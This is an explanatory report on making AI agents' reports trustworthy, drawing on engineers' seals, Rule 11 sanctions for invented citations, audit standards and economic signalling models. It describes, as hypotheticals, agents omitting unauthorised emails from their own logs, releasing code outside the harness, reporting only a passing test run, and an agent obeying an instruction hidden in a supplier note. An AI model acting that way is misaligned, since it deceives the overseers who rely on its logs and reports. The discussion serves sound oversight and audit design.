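Professional discipline can depend on what the signer did, whereas criminal penalties for false records depend on what somebody knew. A state board can discipline an engineer for sealing plans whose preparation she never supervised, even if she honestly believed the plans were sound and she was right. Such discipline addresses a problem the criminal statutes mostly miss, in which a person approves an agent's report in good faith without checking it.

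### What an engineer's seal asserts

US states license engineers, usually after a degree, several years of supervised experience and two exams. A licensed engineer puts her seal, a stamp with her name and licence number, on the plans and reports she is answerable for. By sealing a document, she asserts that she was in "responsible charge" of the work. NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, publishes a template for state statutes called the *Model Law* (2023). It defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers.

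Under NSPE's strict reading of this requirement, the engineer must take part from conception to completion and either make the engineering decisions herself or direct the people who do. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she had no part in producing them.

States define the details of responsible charge differently. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show it, and an engineer must do substantially all of them. They include choosing the method, setting quality controls, talking to the client, reviewing the calculations and correcting errors. New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* requires an engineer to keep records showing that she regularly and effectively supervised her subordinates. So in New Jersey, another self-kept record, which a board can ask to see, partly supports her signature.

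The definitions also differ on liability. The Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility" for the work in responsible charge, while the California Business and Professions Code says the phrase doesn't refer to financial liability. A client can still sue a California engineer for negligence, and insurance may pay the damages but can't restore a lost licence.

North Carolina prohibits engineers from sealing plans unless they were in responsible charge of them. Its licensing board, NCBELS (2024), described a revised rule that requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge and control of the work. The revision also dropped the word "employee", which removes one obstacle in the wording to applying the rule to an AI agent. The board might still not accept an agent's work, because the engineer would have to control it.

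A seal is good evidence to the extent that the engineer would recognise a bad design, had the chance to see it, and had a reason to stop it. Passing her exams suggests that she has the ability, supervising the work gave her the chance, and the threat to her licence gives her the reason. If she seals a design after a glance, the client can infer very little about the design from her exam results.

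### What a lawyer's signature asserts

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every court filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Like a chief financial officer's certificate, this certification is made only to the best of the signer's knowledge. But a lawyer must form her belief "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so she can't excuse an unsupported argument by saying she never checked.

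That requirement dates from 1983. Rule 11 had existed since 1938, but the committee that revised it admitted that it "has not been effective in deterring abuses" (quoted in Goble, *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*).

Under Rule 11, a lawyer may sign a brief that someone else drafted if she checks it properly, but an engineer generally can't seal a design that she first saw after it was finished. Rule 11 is therefore the easier model to apply to agents, and courts have already applied it to AI output many times.

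### Sanctions for invented citations

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, identifies *Mata v. Avianca* as the first federal case to deal with invented citations in a filing. The case was supposed to warn other lawyers. Rodriguez questions whether Rule 11 deters lawyers from filing invented citations and argues for amending the rule.

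*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). It leaves out invented material that no judge noticed and most that was only alleged.

It is unclear whether the number of cases is still rising. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 in all of 2025. But Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number fell in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both could be true if the first-quarter number was unusually high.

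These counts, like the number of prosecutions under section 1519, can't be used to measure how well the threat of punishment deters people, because the database includes only cases where it failed. Legal Reader also reports an analysis in which people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the US cases. They sign under Rule 11 too, but have no licence to lose. Comparing them with lawyers wouldn't isolate the effect of having a licence at stake, because they also lack legal training and often lack access to a proper research database.

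In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in the defence lawyer's brief did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). When the court demanded an explanation, he sent one containing another false citation, then filed a third document citing yet another nonexistent case. He had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. All three rounds could miss the same invented case, whereas looking it up in a court database would have shown whether it existed.

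Because the judge was acting on her own initiative, she had to find bad faith. It was enough that he knew his method would very probably produce false citations and avoided finding out whether it had, even if he did not know the cases were fake. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations. That award gives opposing lawyers a reason to check each other's briefs, which may improve accuracy more than the signature does.

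*Leiske v. Kidd* came from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has its own Rule 11. A senior partner who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee used an AI tool to draft and condense arguments, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and signed the brief, which contained invented quotations. His corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026).

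In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 and required him to pay it personally, because a signer can't delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry. Delaware's rule normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but his firm paid nothing because the court decided it had done what it should. The firm had barred unapproved AI tools, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and trained more than 200 employees.

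Penalties vary widely. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had violated Rule 11 by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction. Goble reports that Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026, partly over an AI-drafted brief and partly because she had neglected her clients.

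### The argument over an AI-specific certification

In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed what people sign when they file in the state's courts. The new representation is that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). The next day Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, proposed a similar addition to the federal rule. In *Rules Suggestion* (2026), she hoped the addition would spare judges from writing their own orders to fill a perceived gap.

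The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules had the question of an AI-specific certification on its agenda for October 21, 2026. According to Baker Botts, the meeting materials recommended against one because Rule 11 already gives courts the tools they need. It is unclear whether the committee accepted that advice. Federal lawyers still sign the existing certification, because even a decision to go ahead would only have begun a long process of drafting and public comment.

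*Flycatcher* supports the recommendation because the judge held that submitting cases without reading them violates the existing rule. Barksdale's version would also have kept the qualification "to the best of" the signer's knowledge. The advantage of Barksdale's wording is that a hurried lawyer, or someone with no legal training, would see exactly what to check.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Denver, has gone further. From January 1, 2027, anyone who signs a filing there will certify that a human independently verified that each authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that each authority supports the point it is cited for. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) notes that the September draft covered only documents prepared with generative AI, while the final rule covers all filings. The broader coverage avoids arguments over what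 counts as AI. It also makes the certificate easier to prove false, because the signer vouches for something a person did.

The Fifth Circuit rejected a proposed AI certification in 2024 and instead warned lawyers that "I used AI" would be no excuse. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* points out that the warning cited the wrong rule, apparently because someone left out a digit.

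### Forty outputs in eight hours

The payments retailer could adopt the same model by having a named engineer sign for each update its agent makes and take responsibility for it. Most US software engineers have no engineering licence to lose, so the retailer would have to hire someone who does or use dismissal as the penalty.

Under the strict reading of responsible charge, the signer would have to be involved before the agent started. She would decide how to make the change, choose the tests, tell the agent when to stop and ask, and correct its mistakes. Engineers already seal designs whose stresses a computer program has calculated, so using an agent wouldn't by itself rule out a seal. But companies buy agents largely to avoid this much supervision.

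If the engineer has 40 agent outputs to sign in an eight-hour day, that leaves 12 minutes for each, with no lunch break. The table uses invented times for different kinds of review.

| Review | Time per output | Outputs in eight hours | What she could honestly sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the final report | 2 minutes | All 40, with time to spare | "I read the agent's account" |
| Compare the report with the saved test output | 12 minutes | 40 | "The report matches the log" |
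| Read the code and repeat the tests herself | 1 hour | 8 | "The tests passed when I ran them" |
| Plan the work, direct it, review it and correct it | 4 hours | 2 | "I was in responsible charge" |

With 12 minutes for each of the 40 updates, she can't truthfully sign the last two statements for all of them. If the retailer's form says "I have reviewed this update and confirm that it is safe", she will be signing a statement that she has no way of knowing is true.

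Her signature could still have some value. Suppose 4 of the 40 outputs are faulty, and her 12-minute check catches half of those without rejecting any sound ones. She then signs 38 outputs, 2 of which are faulty. A sound output is twice as likely to be signed as a faulty one (a likelihood ratio of 2), so her signature raises a reader's confidence in an output from 90% to about 95%. If she signs all 40, the ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence stays at 90%, whatever licence she holds.

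She could instead spend an hour on each of 8 outputs chosen at random. If an hour is enough to find any fault, she has about a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four. That may show that the agent has a problem, but she won't have reviewed the other 32 outputs and shouldn't sign them individually.

Each fault a reviewer finds also takes time to correct. If each of the 4 faulty outputs needs half an hour of correction, only six hours remain for checking, or nine minutes per output. A reviewer with a daily quota therefore has a reason to check less carefully. The retailer can test for this by planting outputs with known faults and counting how many she signs.

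### Someone to answer, or someone to blame

The best argument for sign-off is that it makes a person with something to lose answerable to everyone who relies on the agent's work. The *Flycatcher* judge could question the lawyer under oath about how he had found his cases, but nobody can usefully question the tool he used that way. A signer who expects such questions also has a reason to demand better logs and to refuse to sign without them.

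Professional guidance on AI has so far kept responsibility with people. The Delaware court relied on the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 when it judged the firm's conduct, and a Texas ethics opinion of February 2025 applied the state's existing rules to lawyers' use of generative AI. NSPE's statement on responsible charge predates today's agents, but its objection to after-the-fact review also applies to them.

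Sign-off can also become a formality. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a federal case in Delaware in which a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute. He accepted responsibility for its invented authorities. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules but fined only the other two. Sparing him may have been fair, but a lawyer who gets a brief too late to check it adds almost nothing to its reliability by vouching for it.

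The other risk is that the signer becomes a scapegoat. The partner in *Leiske* wasn't one, because he had the time and authority to check his own brief and had bypassed his firm's controls. The engineer with 40 outputs could become one if her employer wrote an excellent review policy, gave her 12 minutes per output and blamed her when a fault got through. A court that looked only at the policy and the training records might not hold the employer responsible, although its staffing had made the policy impossible to follow.

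To prevent this, the rules could hold the employer jointly responsible unless it shows that its reviewers had enough time to check the work and the power to stop a release. The review log could provide some of that proof. If reviewers approved 40 items a day and refused none in a year, either the agent's work was exceptionally good or the reviewers weren't really checking it.

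## How auditors test information the audited company produced

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its financial statements are fair, based largely on records made by the same people whose figures are being audited. Auditing standards require the auditor to test these records before relying on them. The tests work in much the same way whether or not a record's author could lose a job over a false entry, so they are easier to apply to AI agents than signatures or licences are.

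Auditors of US public companies follow *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created to oversee those auditors. Many other countries use ISA 500, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sometimes with local changes. The Irish version is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023).

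### Accuracy, completeness and detail

Under AS 1105, an auditor who relies on information the company produced must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. ISA 500 has nearly the same requirements.

A list is accurate if its entries are right and complete if nothing is missing, so an accurate list can still leave out half of what it should contain. Detail is a separate requirement, because monthly refund totals can be accurate and complete without showing what the retailer refunded on one afternoon.

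Auditors often test company-produced information poorly. According to *PCAOB Wants Greater Auditor Scrutiny of Company-Produced Information* (2024), in 17% of the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors identified in their 2021 and 2022 cycles, auditors did too little to test the accuracy and completeness of company data, or the controls over it.

In 2024, the PCAOB amended AS 1105 for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. A new paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to its auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. The auditor must find out where the information came from and what the company did to it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows the auditor to skip the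 separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that a change made the information unreliable.

An agent log contains a good deal of information that came from outside the company but was saved by the company's own system. If the payments agent asks the bank for a charge record, for example, the harness may save the bank's reply in the retailer's file. An auditor would want to know whether the harness had shortened or reformatted that reply.

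IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500 in August. It would require auditors to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, rather than "consider" it as they must now. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, lists the attributes they would judge, as far as each matters to the test: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final standard. The standard would apply to financial years beginning roughly 18 months later.

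### Which sources auditors trust more

Both standards rank evidence by where it comes from and how the auditor got it. The right-hand column applies the ranking to the payments dispute.

| General rule | Example from the payments dispute |
|---|---|
| A knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than one inside it | The bank's charge entries over the retailer's log |
| Company records are more reliable when the controls over them work | A log from a harness that nobody can change without review, over one that any engineer can edit |
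| Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than indirect evidence | Repeating the tests over reading the saved result |
| Originals are more reliable than copies or converted files | The test server's own file over the harness's extract |
| Written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence (ISA 500 only) | A log saved during the run over an engineer's recollection |

ISA 500 recognises important exceptions to these generalisations. An outside source may know nothing about the point at issue, as the bank knows nothing about the tests. Written evidence may also come late, such as an explanation the agent writes a week after the update.

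Under both standards, more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for its poor quality, just as repeating a claim doesn't multiply its likelihood ratio. Consistent evidence from different sources is worth more than the same items considered individually.

When a company uses a specialist, such as an actuary who estimates its pension debts, AS 1105 requires the auditor to assess the specialist's licence, experience and reputation, and how far the company can influence the result. The weaker the specialist's credentials or independence, the more persuasive the other evidence must be. Even if the actuary is excellent, the auditor must test the company's data and evaluate the assumptions and methods. AS 1105 defines a specialist as a person or firm, so an AI agent that estimates refunds doesn't qualify. The auditor would have no licence to assess, but could still test the data.

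### Management representation letters

Near the end of an audit, the company's managers sign a letter to the auditor. They confirm, among other things, that they have given her all the relevant records and that the company has recorded all its transactions. The letter resembles the certificates that the chief executive and chief financial officer sign for the SEC, but it goes to the auditor. The US standard AS 2805 and the international standard ISA 580 require her to obtain the letter, and neither allows her to substitute it for other evidence.

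The letter records what managers told the auditor in conversation, which makes misunderstanding or later denial less likely. It also covers matters that few documents can prove, such as whether managers intend to close a warehouse. ISA 500 suggests checking a statement of intent by looking at whether the managers have carried out their past plans, why they chose this one, and whether they are able to carry it out.

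Management's signed letter is weak proof that the accounts are right because it repeats the claim the auditor is testing. Managers who had knowingly left debts out of the accounts would probably sign it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of honest management teams sign and 95% of dishonest ones do. A signed letter then has a likelihood ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04, in favour of honesty, while a refusal has a ratio of 5/1 in favour of dishonesty. ISA 500 accordingly counts a refusal to give a requested representation as evidence.

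An agent's final report is much like the letter. An auditor would want it because it fixes the agent's account in writing, but she would still need the test output.

### Testing a list of unpaid invoices

The payments retailer's accountant gives the auditor a list of 400 supplier invoices that were unpaid on December 31, totalling $3.1 million. Unpaid invoices are debts, so a retailer that wants to look financially healthier has a reason to leave some out.

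The auditor first checks how the accountant produced the list. The accountant ran a report from the purchasing system on January 4, with settings that included only invoices a manager had approved. The list therefore leaves out money the retailer owes for goods that have arrived but whose invoices are waiting for approval. The auditor has the report run again with the right settings while she watches, adds up the entries and compares the total with the ledger.

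Next she picks 25 entries at random and traces each one to the supplier's invoice and the warehouse's delivery record. This tests whether the debts are real and the amounts correct. If 20 of the 400 entries were wrong, she would have about a 73% chance of picking at least one. She can use a random sample to estimate the errors in the whole list. Under AS 1105, she can't do that with entries she chose because they looked suspicious. Similarly, an engineer who opens only the odd-looking agent logs can't use them to estimate the errors in all the logs.

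Checking entries this way will never reveal a missing invoice, even if she checks all 400. To look for omissions, she has to start from other records and trace them back to the list. ISA 500 suggests payments made after the year end, suppliers' own statements, and delivery records with no matching invoice. Suppose the retailer paid a packaging supplier $48,000 on January 9 for boxes the warehouse received on December 28, but the invoice isn't on the list. It should be, because the boxes arrived before the year end. The auditor then has to find out why it is missing and whether other invoices were left out for the same reason.

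Whoever made the list must not control the second set of records. An accountant who hid an invoice could also delay paying it until March, after the auditor had finished checking payments. He would find it much harder to change the supplier's statement.

### Testing an agent log the same way

Suppose the retailer claims that every update its payments agent released in March first passed all the payments tests, and produces 58 logs to prove it.

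The auditor again asks how the system produced the records. She needs to know which version of the harness wrote each log, what that version leaves out, and whether it cuts off long outputs. She will learn very little from a program that checks the format of the logs. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, introduced 164 defects, one at a time, into made-up records of decisions and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every record with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank.

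She then takes a random sample of updates from the logs and compares the saved test results with those on the test server, and the logged release times with those on the release server. She also needs enough detail to identify the version of the code, because "142 tests passed" is no help if the agent tested one version and released another.

Finally, she works back from the release server to the logs. If the server lists 61 releases from the agent's account in March, three have no log. An engineer might have made them by hand from the same account, the harness might have lost their logs, or the agent might have found a way to release code outside the harness. Until the auditor knows which, she can't say every update passed.

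This last test works for releases because a release leaves a trace on another system, but much of what an agent does leaves no such trace. If the agent ran the payments tests four times on its own machine, failed the first three times, and the harness saved only the fourth run, the release server's records would be the same as if the agent had run the tests once and passed.

### Stating a claim so that records can settle it

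Zhao adapts audit practice to statements that operators make about their agents. A claim is auditable, on this definition, when the operator specifies four things in advance:

1. the policy the agent must follow, and its version;
2. the actions and the period the claim covers;
3. the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

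An auditor can't test the claim "Our agent is safe" as worded, nor the claim by Zhao's hypothetical firm that a person approves every external email. An auditable version of the firm's claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by a permission that a signed-in person had approved beforehand. The permission had to name the recipient and identify the attachment. This version is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents at once.

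Three systems hold the records: the agent's log, an authorisation server that issues the permissions, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. The records contradict the claim if they establish a violation. They support it if they show that no relevant email is missing and that each one met the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

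| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sent on March 4 | All three records agree on it, and the server shows a prior approval | Met the policy |
| Sent on March 6 to a press address | The chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission | Broke the policy, so the claim about March is contradicted |
| One with no permission reference | The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | Undecidable |
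| One missing from the agent's log | The gateway recorded it, but a person might have used the agent's account | Undecidable |

The chat confirmation doesn't establish that the second email was permitted, because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. For the same reason, companies have long separated the person who approves a payment from the person who makes it. Reporting the third email as a violation would be a mistake, since permission may have been given and the record of it lost with the log.

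Zhao invented these records for teaching and hasn't tested the method on a working system.

### Why the agent's own log can't prove that nothing is missing

Zhao also proves a limit on what one party's records can establish. An agent might send 200 emails in March, all with permission, and log all 200. Or it might send the same 200, then email a newspaper without permission and leave that email out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

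An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "contradicted" would be wrong in the first case and "supported" would be wrong in the second. The same is true of a log of any length if the agent could have committed a violation that appears in no independent record. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because leaving out the email doesn't change any of the entries they protect.

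The proof relies on a simplified model with these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may leave actions out, but never invent one.
- Independent systems, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter those records.
- An approval that an independent system records under someone's account really came from that person.
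- A verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" must never be wrong.

Contrary to the first assumption, real harnesses can write false entries. The result about omissions still holds, because a log that may contain inventions as well as gaps can establish even less. However, the possibility of false entries does weaken some contradictions. In the press email case, the agent's own entry helps to show that the agent sent the email, and an auditor who thought the entry might be false would need the gateway to identify the sender.

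The assumption about independent systems is more doubtful. Zhao counts a gateway run by another team at the same firm as independent, whereas AS 1105 reserves its highest ranking for sources outside the company. The retailer can change the records on its release server even though the agent can't. Those records may be enough for the retailer's own engineers, who want to know what the agent did, but customers who suspect the retailer itself would want the bank's records.

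The last assumption sets a higher standard than auditors use. They aim for reasonable assurance, which means reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level. By that standard, a clean log can be useful evidence. If a harness records 90% of violations, a log containing none is ten times as likely when there was no violation as when there was one. But someone has to measure that rate, and the only way is to compare the harness's logs with a fuller record of the same runs.

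The proof also shows why one bad email can outweigh thousands of good entries. The claim covers every email, so a single exception makes it false. A clean entry shows only that one email met the policy, and is not evidence about emails that have no entry. But the auditor can conclude that the press email was an exception only because the authorisation server's log was complete and showed no permission for it.

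A single exception, such as the press email, disproves a claim that a person approved every external email. A claim that a person approved at least 99% of them could still be true, just as financial statements can be right in all material respects with one small invoice missing. The operator would still need an independent count of all the emails to support the percentage.

### Grading the independence of the audit

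An operator with thousands of logs may well use a second AI agent to check them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes giving such an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3, for the independence of its auditor, its model and its evidence. The lowest of the three is the grade for the whole audit.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | The auditor's model and tools | The evidence |
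|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same as the agent's | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools | Logs that the operator or model provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate firm that the operator pays | Another vendor's model and tools | Signed records whose fingerprints an outside witness holds |
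| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI components, with ordinary programs for the key checks | Records from hardware that certifies which code produced them |

If the retailer's internal auditors used another copy of the payments agent's model to read the harness's logs, they would score 1, 0 and 1, for an overall grade of 0. The grade would still be 0 even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

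Two agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an agent that compares invoices with orders and deliveries. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent obeys it by suppressing a warning. A second agent on the same model may read the note and obey it too.

If the agent and its auditor each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is

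p² + ρp(1 − p)

When each misses 10% of faults, independent reviewers both miss 1%. Perfectly correlated ones both miss 10%, so the second adds nothing. Using a different vendor's model helps less than one might hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that carried only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level both reviewers would miss about 5% of faults. (The judges were scoring text, so auditors might differ.)

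Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate that an internal team using a same-family agent and provider logs would catch and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They assume that the second agent catches 9.9% of what the first one missed and that the team reports 60% of what it catches. Other plausible values give estimates from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The evidence grade covers tampering but not omissions. In one survey they cite, a verification company recorded 3,413 public web addresses. For 74 of them, the download was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's reader. A fingerprint of such a download can be correct, signed and witnessed, and still cover only part of the page. They therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it excluded. An auditor would still have to test that statement, since it comes from whoever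 made the record.

Grading an audit by its lowest score is easy to understand but can rank audits badly. In the paper's model, an audit by an internal team that uses a different vendor's model, ordinary checking programs and certified records gets a grade of 1 but finds 51.6% of faults in its worst category. An audit that scores 2 on all three scales gets a higher grade but finds 45.8%. A customer comparing two audits should therefore ask for all three scores.

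## Formal models of when an interested party's report is informative

An auditor tests whether a particular record is right. Economists have studied the more general problem of what an interested party would report if he thought ahead, and what a reader who knew this should believe. They state the assumptions of their models exactly, so we can set the party's penalty for a false report to zero and work out how informative his report would still be.

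Suppose a human contractor updates the retailer's payments service. He knows how ready the new version is, on a scale from 0 to 100. The engineer in charge doesn't, and she considers every score equally likely. She wants the percentage of customer traffic sent to the new version to equal its score, so a version that scores 40 would handle 40% of payments. The contractor earns a fee on each payment the new version handles, so he wants it to get more traffic than that. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the actual percentage and the one they prefer.

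### Cheap talk

Economists call a report cheap talk if nobody can check it and lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a report can reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The reader can learn more when their preferences are closer to the reporter's. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the proof, but the theorem still holds.

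Suppose the contractor wants ten percentage points more traffic than the engineer does. If she believed a report of 40, he would say 50 when the truth was 40. If she subtracted ten to correct for this, he would say 60. Precise reports are therefore not credible, but two vague ones can be. He says "not ready" if the score is below 30 and "ready" if it is above, and she sends 15% or 65% of traffic, the midpoint of each range. At a score of exactly 30 he would like 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so he gains nothing by switching reports.

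Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives a formula for the largest number of ranges in this standard example. With the bias b measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it is the smallest whole number that is at least

−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)

| Extra traffic the contractor wants | Most ranges his report can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 25 points or more | 1, so she learns nothing |

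With a ten-point bias, the engineer's average squared error is about 308, compared with 833 if she ignored him and always sent 50%. If she let him set the traffic himself, he would always set it ten points too high, for a squared error of only 100. Kartik credits Wouter Dessein with the general result, which in this example means that delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk is informative at all. This supports letting an agent decide instead of report only if the agent's bias is small and steady.

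A contractor who wanted all the traffic whatever the score would say whatever achieved that. His report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Lying at a cost

Kartik's model assumes that lying harms the sender, and that the harm grows faster than the size of the lie. The harm may come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying figures, or a dislike of lying. In the standard example, a report can then be informative even when the sender's bias is too large for cheap talk to be informative.

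Suppose the contractor wants 25 extra points, enough to make cheap talk useless, and that overstating the score by ten points is as bad for him as having the traffic ten points away from the level he prefers. Kartik's equations then give roughly these results.

| True score | Contractor's claim | Engineer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 | 74 | 50 |
| Anything from 66 to 100 | 100 | 83, the middle of the range |

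Below 66, he exaggerates, but she isn't fooled because she expects it. He can't simply stop, because she would read an honest 40 as 20. He bears the cost of lying but gains no extra traffic.

At the top of the scale he has no higher claim to make, so he gives a version that scores 70 the same report as a perfect one. "All tests passed" has this problem, since an agent can't make a stronger claim about the tests. A reader can't discount it by a fixed amount, as she can discount 74 to 50. She can only average over the good and mediocre runs that lead to the same sentence. Kartik notes that when claims have no upper limit, even a small cost of lying can let the reader recover the truth completely.

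As the penalty for a false claim falls to zero, almost every claim in this example becomes 100, and the engineer is back to guessing. Even without a penalty, he can have a reason to hold back if she might take his claim literally, because too large a claim could bring more traffic than even he wants. But this doesn't help when the author only wants the reader to accept the work, because the author then has no reason to worry about being believed too much.

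### When readers notice silence

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a persuasion game in which a salesman may conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them, and the buyer can tell when he is concealing something. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. Grossman had reached the same result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), by what Milgrom calls essentially the same argument.

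Suppose the contractor's score is 25, 50, 75 or 100 with equal probability, and he can release a certified copy of it from the test server. If he stayed silent whatever his score, the engineer would assume the average, 62.5, so he would do better to release a 75 or a 100. Silence would then mean 25 or 50, an average of 37.5, so he would release a 50 too. He would then withhold only a 25, so the engineer can infer that score from his silence.

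This requires no penalty for silence, but something has to prevent false claims. Milgrom suggests either a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law. Such a law relies on punishing someone, so only the demonstration is available for an agent. The engineer must therefore be able to repeat the test or look up the result.

The engineer must also notice what is missing. Zhao proved that an agent's own log can't show that it is complete, but the retailer can decide in advance what every report must contain. If the report form has fields for the number of test runs, failures and skipped tests, a blank is obvious. With a free-form report, the engineer may not think to ask about skipped tests, and the agent may never have counted them.

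Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a faulty version of the payments service passes the tests 30% of the time, because results vary between runs, while a sound version always passes. If the agent runs the tests once, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. If the agent ran them four times and reported only the best run, it would report a pass for a faulty version 76% of the time, and the ratio would fall to 1.3.

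The engineer can make that adjustment only if she knows there were four runs. Milgrom mentioned the case in which the buyer can't verify how many pieces of data exist, but didn't analyse it. Someone reading the report of an agent that tests code on its own machine is often in that buyer's position.

### Gain, detection and penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by doing something else. If the gain is Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is equivalent to losing f, the expected utility of the offence is

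p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

For someone indifferent to risk who would otherwise get nothing, the offence pays if the gain, Y, is greater than the expected penalty, p × f. Suppose the contractor will receive a $2,000 bonus for falsely reporting that the tests passed, and has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $15,000. The expected penalty is $1,500, so the lie pays. It stops paying if the chance of being caught rises to 15% or the penalty rises to $25,000.

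Detection and punishment can therefore substitute for each other, and punishment is often cheaper. Becker finds that because police and courts cost money, society loses least by catching very few offenders and punishing them very heavily, provided offenders are indifferent to risk. Section 1519's 20-year maximum sentence and handful of prosecutions resemble that policy, whether or not Congress intended it.

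The retailer can't make this trade with an agent. If f is zero, p × f is zero however often anyone checks, so any lie with a positive gain is worth telling. Cancelling the bonus whenever a lie is detected isn't enough either. At a detection rate of 90%, lying still brings an expected $200, while honestly admitting failure brings nothing. Paying $300 for an honest admission would make it more profitable than lying, but would also encourage false admissions of failure after successful runs.

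Frequent checks are still worth having. They catch 90% of the false claims before the engineer acts on them, even if they deter none.

### What remains for an agent

If the contractor is replaced by an agent that faces no penalty, the cheap talk model implies that the agent's reports are informative only to the extent that training has made them serve the same end as the reader's. The engineer can't see the size of the agent's bias, and the table of ranges shows how quickly reports lose precision as the bias grows. She would have to estimate the bias from runs whose results she already knew.

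Checkable claims depend much less on the agent's aims, because the engineer can compare them with the test server's own record.

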